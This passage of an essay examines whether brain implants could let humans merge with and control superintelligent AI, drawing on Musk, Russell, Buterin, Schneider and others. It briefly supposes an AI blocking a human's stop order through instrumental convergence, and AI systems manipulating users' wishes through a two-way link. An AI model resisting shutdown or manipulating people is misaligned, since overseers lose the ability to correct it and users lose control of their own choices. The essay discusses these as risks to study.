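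Estimates for speech vary as well. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 languages that found speech conveys about 39 bits per second in all of them, because faster languages carry less information per syllable. That is three times Zheng and Meister's figure for English narration. Much of the gap probably comes from how much of a sentence each method treats as predictable. If 39 is right, the October result looks even less like an enhancement, because an enhancement would have to be faster than ordinary speech.

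Paradromics sells high-capacity implants, so it might have the most to lose from a limit of this kind. Yet in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the company's Matt Angle agrees that perception and behaviour seem to stay below 50 bits per second across a wide range of tasks. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* still argues for capturing much more neural data. Jiang (2026), who has no product to sell, explains a good engineering reason for doing so in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* The intention that a decoder has to detect is buried in noisy activity spread across the brain, so recovering even a few bits reliably may take an enormous recording. More electrodes can reduce mistakes and make control steadier without speeding up the user's decisions.

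Jiang distinguishes what the electrodes record, what a decoder can extract, and what the user means to express. Paradromics' *Think Fast* confuses these when it compares the 200 bits per second from the company's sheep study with the early cursor scores of Neuralink's users and calls the Paradromics device over 20 times faster. The distinction matters more as decoders improve, because a very good one might pick up words that the user is silently reading or has considered and rejected. The user would then have to confirm which words to send. Jiang expects real gains from prediction, which could spare the user some of that work, but approving a message still takes time.

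None of this proves Musk wrong. Zheng and Meister measured people using ordinary bodies, and Jiang allows that a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist behind what those people do. Implants could eventually provide a test. Musk wants to give paralysed users a higher data rate than a healthy person's, and if one of them could make deliberate choices at 100 bits per second for an hour, that would be strong evidence against the supposed limit. So far, the best implant users move a cursor about as fast as a healthy person with a mouse, as Zheng and Meister would expect.

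### A short command to an AI agent

In an October 2026 prototype, a participant started an AI agent by imagining speech. The agent ran on Grok, the AI model made by Musk's company xAI, so this was a brain linked to an AI in a fairly literal sense. But one short command set off many steps. At the rate of the October speech result, a ten-word command takes eight seconds to give. A link a thousand times faster would save almost all of that time, but the saving would hardly matter if the agent then worked for an hour.

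Musk could reply that short commands suit only simple requests. He told Fridman that a phone's biggest problem is working out what its owner wants. An agent that guesses wrong for an hour wastes more time than a slow typist would. People with complicated wishes do need to convey more, but they don't have to convey all of it when they make the request. Musk described memes as data compression, in which a few symbols call up a structure of ideas that the other person already has. Jiang makes the same point about conversation. Similarly, an agent that has read someone's correspondence and knows how the last project went can do a lot with one sentence.

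An earlier Neuralink participant, Bradford Smith, used AI in this way to answer questions online. He told MIT Technology Review, as quoted in Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan*, that he had asked Grok to turn his text into full answers. This helps a man who types slowly, and it raises his output in words much more than his output in bits, because Grok supplies the extra words. Bandwidth therefore seems to matter less than Musk says for getting things done with AI, and the AI's ability to understand a brief instruction matters more. Whether a faster link would give people control over what the agent does next is a separate question.

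### Whether enhancement could arrive in time

Even if Musk is right about bandwidth, healthy people would need the implants before superintelligence arrived, and his estimates of when they will be ready have moved later. In 2018 he told Axios that the interface was "probably on the order of a decade" away, or about 2028. In 2024 he said the "futuristic cyborg" he had in mind was 10 to 15 years away, or 2034 to 2039, although he thought Fridman could probably get some sort of implant in under 10.

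He also set a sensible condition, saying that Neuralink might consider augmenting healthy people once thousands of users had lived with the device for years at minimal risk. In November 2026, Neuralink had just over 30 participants. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company has not announced how many people its newly approved ALS trial will include or how long it will run, and that a successful trial would not automatically allow Neuralink to sell the implant. Neuralink plans to enrol about six people in the speech trial. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), that trial's main measure is harm from the device or the surgery over the first 12 months, and speech performance is secondary.

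Medical use helps companies work toward enhancement. In MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk promises human-to-human telepathy. Don’t believe it*, the neurosurgery researcher Shaun Patel called it a "foothold" that lets a company develop batteries and the other parts enhancement would need. Someone who cannot speak may accept the risk of brain surgery to communicate at six bits per second, but that is slower than a healthy person can already talk. Regulators would presumably want evidence of a large benefit, and nobody can collect that evidence until an implant clearly outperforms a voice or a keyboard.

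AI developers face no comparable wait. Even if Kurzweil's and Altman's forecasts are several years too early, superintelligence could easily arrive before brain implants have the thousands of long-term users that Musk wants to see first. AI might shorten the wait by designing better electrodes and decoders, but collecting five years of safety data would still take five years. A superintelligence might find a way around even that, perhaps by designing a device that doesn't require surgery, but people would then be relying on the superintelligence to build their link to it.

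## Whether merged humans would stay in control and remain themselves

Suppose a healthy person could have a fast, safe, two-way link to a superintelligence. Musk has suggested that such a link "maybe solves the control problem", ITPro reported. But the link would only carry information. The AI could receive a perfect account of what the person wants and still have no reason to act on it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains why in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). Developers usually build AI systems to pursue a fixed objective, and more intelligence makes a system better at reaching that objective without improving the objective. A self-driving car that becomes a better driver will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. Similarly, a machine may understand that its plan causes problems for people and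 carry it out anyway, because those problems don't count against the goal it was built to pursue.

Musk's argument has some merit here. Russell thinks the danger arises because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly, and a link that conveyed much more about their wishes would leave less unspecified. A faster link could make an AI that already cared about those wishes much better at satisfying them. But making the AI care is the harder part, as it is with Altman's team.

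With a fast link, someone might also need only milliseconds to tell the AI to stop. But instrumental convergence gives an AI system a reason to block such an order, and Russell points out that a superintelligent system would have anticipated it.

### Influence in the other direction

A two-way link would also give the AI a way to change what the person wants, as Russell thinks social media algorithms already do to get more clicks. Musk raised a similar worry in 2018, when he told Axios that AI could hone propaganda by tracking how people reacted online and improving the message "within milliseconds". A brain link could supply better feedback than clicks, perhaps including reactions the user had not noticed.

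*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany, 2025) considers a paralysed person who controls a robotic arm. The brain starts preparing a movement before the person is aware of intending it. A decoder that used this early activity could make the arm move more fluently, but it might also start movements the person had not yet decided to make. Developers who scored the decoder only on performance might reward it for doing so. The person cannot see how the decoder has interpreted their neurons, as they could see a mistyped letter, and the arm may move before they can object.

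Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a second AI model, a "guardian", to supervise the first. It would let early brain activity make the arm more responsive but would wait for a conscious intention before allowing a movement. It would also compare the decoder's predictions with what the user then did, and recalibrate the system if they diverged. This could work well for an arm, since the user soon knows whether it reached for the right cup, but it would work less well for a link that suggested opinions. If an AI system has nudged someone towards a choice, the choice will match its prediction, so the comparison will show no error.

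*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) also treats this as a central risk. It compares brain interfaces with organoids, small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue, as ways for people to keep up with AI. It associates organoids with a risk to the user's identity, and interfaces with a risk that the user's consent is not authentic. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis has a milder worry that does not depend on manipulation. He told Noema that people who rely heavily on computers will begin to resemble them, because the brain adapts to what it does, and that their range of behaviour will shrink.

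### Whether the AI would need its human partner

Even an AI system that never manipulated anyone might gain little from having a person attached. The Conversation's *Merging our brains with machines won't stop the rise of the robots*, written a week after Musk's Dubai talk, argued that people might at first do things AI could not, such as make decisions that depend on context, but that there would be less reason to include them as the technology improved. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, likewise expects the human part of a combined system to become a bottleneck.

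A made-up example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a job involves 100 decisions, the human half of a merged pair takes five seconds to approve each one, and the AI's share of the work takes 60 seconds. The pair needs 560 seconds, while the AI alone would need 60, so including the person makes the job about nine times slower. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the pair needs 506 seconds and the AI alone needs 6. Including the person now makes the job about 84 times slower, although the person is no slower than before. A better link would reduce only the time spent transmitting each answer, and if Zheng and Meister are right about the limits on human thought, most of the five seconds is spent thinking.

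A company that dropped the approvals could therefore do far more work than a competitor that kept them. A human-AI pair could catch up by having the person approve only the three most important decisions, but the AI would then choose which decisions those were, and the person would lose a good deal of control.

Companies still have reasons to keep a person involved. Speed matters less when mistakes are expensive, and a company that lets a badly aligned AI run unsupervised may soon go out of business. Governments could also require human approval for some decisions. Such a rule would have to bind every serious competitor, though, and governments able to enforce it could probably also protect people who had never merged.

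Russell objects to the whole approach, remarking in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if we need brain surgery to survive our own inventions, we have probably made a mistake earlier. He would rather change the AI, building machines that are unsure of human preferences and have to learn them, instead of machines with fixed objectives. This is a good reply to anyone who presents merging as the only option, but it doesn't help much if other developers build the dangerous kind of AI anyway.

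### The case for merging anyway

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, argued in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that someone would eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government became powerful enough to stop every small group with computer chips. He did not want to give any single body that much power. He also doubted that competing superintelligences would keep each other in check, because the strongest might quickly pull ahead. Even if they did stay balanced, he thought humans might end up as their pets.

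Buterin instead proposes keeping people involved at each step of the AI's work. He would start with ordinary software, such as image editors in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a draft. Brain-computer interfaces would come next, cutting the exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Eventually, people might upload their minds. He expects this to be safer because people who give feedback throughout have less reason to hand the high-level planning to the AI. He also thinks it gives developers something to build, whereas much of the AI safety movement simply tells them to stop.

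The image editor is the most convincing part of this plan, because people will use it whenever it produces better pictures. The brain interface is less convincing, since it speeds up communication with the AI but not the person's judgement. Buterin has a fair reply to some of the other objections. He admits brain links would be dangerous and might favour the powerful, but he thinks a superintelligence acting independently of people would be worse on both counts.

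Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, promises less in *Humanity's Next Leap*, published in Hyperdimensional. He thinks augmenting the brain is "likely the only way" for people to keep up with the information and complexity AI will produce, but says "we have no idea" whether it will be enough. He focuses on devices that need no surgery, such as earbuds that measure brain activity. These might let AI use people's tacit knowledge, which is what they know but can't put into words. For example, if someone had a half-formed essay in mind, the AI could pick up the connections between its themes and write the essay.

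Ball compares this with the invention of writing, which let people examine their own thoughts and build longer chains of reasoning. He concedes that a better user interface might be all people need. He wants people to understand what is going on, which is a more modest and more plausible goal than control. Someone who understands an AI's plan is better able to object to it but may still be unable to stop it.

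### Whether the person would survive

The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a problem that would remain even if the AI were perfectly obedient. In a 2019 op-ed for the Financial Times, quoted by The Next Web (2019), she argued that merging with AI could amount to "suicide for the human mind". In her view, chips could augment intelligence, but "there will be a point at which you end your life".

In *The Future of the Mind* (2019), Schneider describes someone who gets a chip to improve working memory, adds another years later to connect to the internet, and keeps adding more. "At what point will you even be you?" she asks. The answer depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Schneider sets out several theories in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You* published in Nautilus, and two of them give quite different answers.

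According to the psychological continuity theory, people are essentially their overall psychological make-up, including their memories and their ability to reflect on themselves. Suppose surgeons replace someone's brain with chips in 100 small steps, and each chip does exactly what the tissue it replaced did. After every operation, the patient remembers the same childhood and tells the same jokes. On this theory, the patient is still the same person after the last operation, even though none of the original brain is left.

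But Schneider's patient wants enhancements, which are meant to change the patient. If each step alters one per cent of the patient's memories and character, nobody will notice much difference after any single operation, but after many of them the patient may have almost nothing in common with the person who began. The patient would survive this under versions of the theory that require only an unbroken chain of small changes, just as a child survives growing up, but not under versions that require much of the original psychology to remain.

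The bodily continuity theory, which Schneider calls brain-based materialism, identifies people with their bodies and brains. On this view, the first chip is harmless because people survive losing a little brain tissue. By the hundredth step, the brain is gone and the person no longer exists, even if the chips have preserved every memory. No single operation is obviously the fatal one, and a patient who felt fine after each step would have no warning.

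Defenders of merging can point out that the body constantly replaces its own material. Kurzweil, whom Schneider quotes, compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. But ordinary replacement produces more living brain tissue, so someone who thinks a person is a living brain can consistently object to replacing that tissue with silicon.

Schneider objects to Kurzweil's view because patterns can be copied. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, Jake Sullivan has a brain tumour and pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. The scan works, but Jake climbs out of the machine in his old body, still dying. The android has the same pattern, so the pattern alone cannot be what makes someone Jake. Schneider suggests also requiring that a person follow a continuous path through space and time, which the android does not do.

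This is a strong argument against uploading as a way to survive, but a much weaker one against gradual replacement, because the patient with 100 chips never leaves the operating table and there is never a second patient. Under a theory that required both the right pattern and a continuous path, this patient would survive.

Outsourcing falls between the two cases. According to an online summary, Schneider's op-ed borrows a device called the jewel from a short story by Greg Egan. Doctors implant the jewel at birth, and by adulthood it has learned to imitate its owner's thoughts and behaviour. Schneider doubts that it could ever be the owner, even if it works perfectly. While the brain is still there, the jewel looks more like Jake's android than like a replacement part, so discarding the brain would be a bad idea.

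Another risk doesn't depend on either theory. If chips cannot support consciousness, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for it would end the patient's experience while the body went on behaving normally, so the patient's friends might never find out.

The best-known reply to worries about outsourcing thought is *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that minds already reach beyond the skull. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps what he needs to remember in a notebook. To get to a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while another museum-goer, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. They count the notebook partly because he always has it with him, can easily consult it and automatically trusts it. If they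 are right, someone who moves some thinking into a chip may be gaining a larger mind.

This reply works well for memory but less well for judgement. Otto wrote the entries himself and believed them at the time, whereas an AI system reaches conclusions that its user has never considered. *Position* (2026) accepts that AI can become part of the self but argues that person and AI must then regulate each other. It warns of failures such as "cognitive surrender", in which the person stops judging and accepts what the AI concludes. The reply also doesn't settle the replacement case, because Otto still has his brain.

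The danger therefore depends heavily on the kind of merge:

| Kind of merge | Psychological continuity | Bodily continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor or speech implant | Same person | Same person |
| One memory chip | Same person | Same person |
| Gradual replacement of the brain with chips that work identically | Same person | The person dies at some point |
| Enhancements that transform memory and character but keep the brain | Depends on the version | Same person |
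| Scan and upload | Original and copy both qualify | The copy is someone else |

The objection is strongest against uploading and against Kurzweil's forecast that the non-biological part of the mind will eventually predominate. It doesn't apply to a cursor implant such as T15's, which records his attempted movements and leaves his memories, character and brain in place. Friendship with a chatbot doesn't replace any of the brain either, though it could change someone's character, as human friendships do.

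### Who would own the link

Musk also argues for brain links because he worries that governments and large corporations will otherwise monopolise intelligence. If everyone had a fast link to a powerful AI system, no government or company could simply keep its benefits to itself. Many people share Musk's worry. Buterin ran nine small online polls, and in each one a majority preferred that everyone wait ten years for advanced AI rather than have one group get it ten years early.

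A brain link gives its user access to an AI system that somebody else owns. Musk owns more than half of Neuralink, whose prototype ran on his own company's Grok, and OpenAI has a stake in Merge Labs. Such a company could raise its prices, change the model or cut people off. Phone users can switch AI services fairly easily, but someone with an implant might need another operation to do so.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe an Australian woman with epilepsy whose implant predicted her seizures. When the company behind it collapsed, she had to have the device removed, which she described as "taking away a part of me". If Clark and Chalmers are right, this may have been literally true. Their theory makes merging less of a threat to identity, but it makes ownership more worrying, because a bankrupt company's assets could include part of somebody's mind.

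Unequal access is a second problem. Ball expects people who merge to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". He is sceptical of early regulation but thinks governments will eventually have to protect people who opt out, and he isn't sure they can. Making the links cheap would let more people have one, but it would also increase the pressure on those who refused, because they would have more merged competitors. Governments may be among the first to want an advantage. *AI as IA* (2025) cites reports that the American and Chinese militaries are considering brain interfaces that would let soldiers communicate silently and make decisions faster.

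The link would also expose neural data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that one decoder needed hours of a volunteer's brain scans to produce even a rough paraphrase of the words the person had in mind, and that consumer headsets give only crude estimates of stress or focus. They warn that treating all such data as equally sensitive could hold back useful research. But a link good enough for Musk's purposes would reveal far more. Ball asks what a subpoena or a search warrant would mean when the records include what someone was thinking.

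Bhattacharjee and colleagues want the AI in a brain interface to owe its user loyalty, care and confidentiality, as a doctor or lawyer does. Loyalty would require the AI to put the user's welfare ahead of the company's profit. This would improve on the social media feeds that Altman complained about, but the company would still be training the model that was supposed to be loyal to the user. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider goes further and says that AI companies should not decide questions about the shape of the mind.

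In November 2025, the 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It asks governments to:

- require explicit opt-in or another legal basis before anyone collects or shares neural data, except in life-threatening emergencies;
- make any use at work strictly voluntary, let workers opt out at any time, and stop employers from using neural data for purposes the workers have not agreed to;
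- promote fair access across incomes and countries, and make sure that rules on enhancement do not worsen inequality;
- keep devices meant purely to improve performance away from healthy children.

Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* adds that governments should prohibit direct or indirect pressure on people to enhance themselves, and enhancements that undermine dignity, identity or equal opportunity. It says they should also restrict the use of neural data for "nudging" and ban the use of neurotechnology to market to people while they sleep. UNESCO's recommendation is not legally binding, but it may influence later laws, since its 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the European Union's AI Act.

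These measures would deal with many of the dangers to privacy, but none of them would stop one company from owning both the implant and the AI. The ban on pressure would be especially hard to enforce if Musk turned out to be right about bandwidth. An employer could follow every rule, never mention implants and promote whoever got the most done. Workers without an implant would soon understand that they needed one to keep up.
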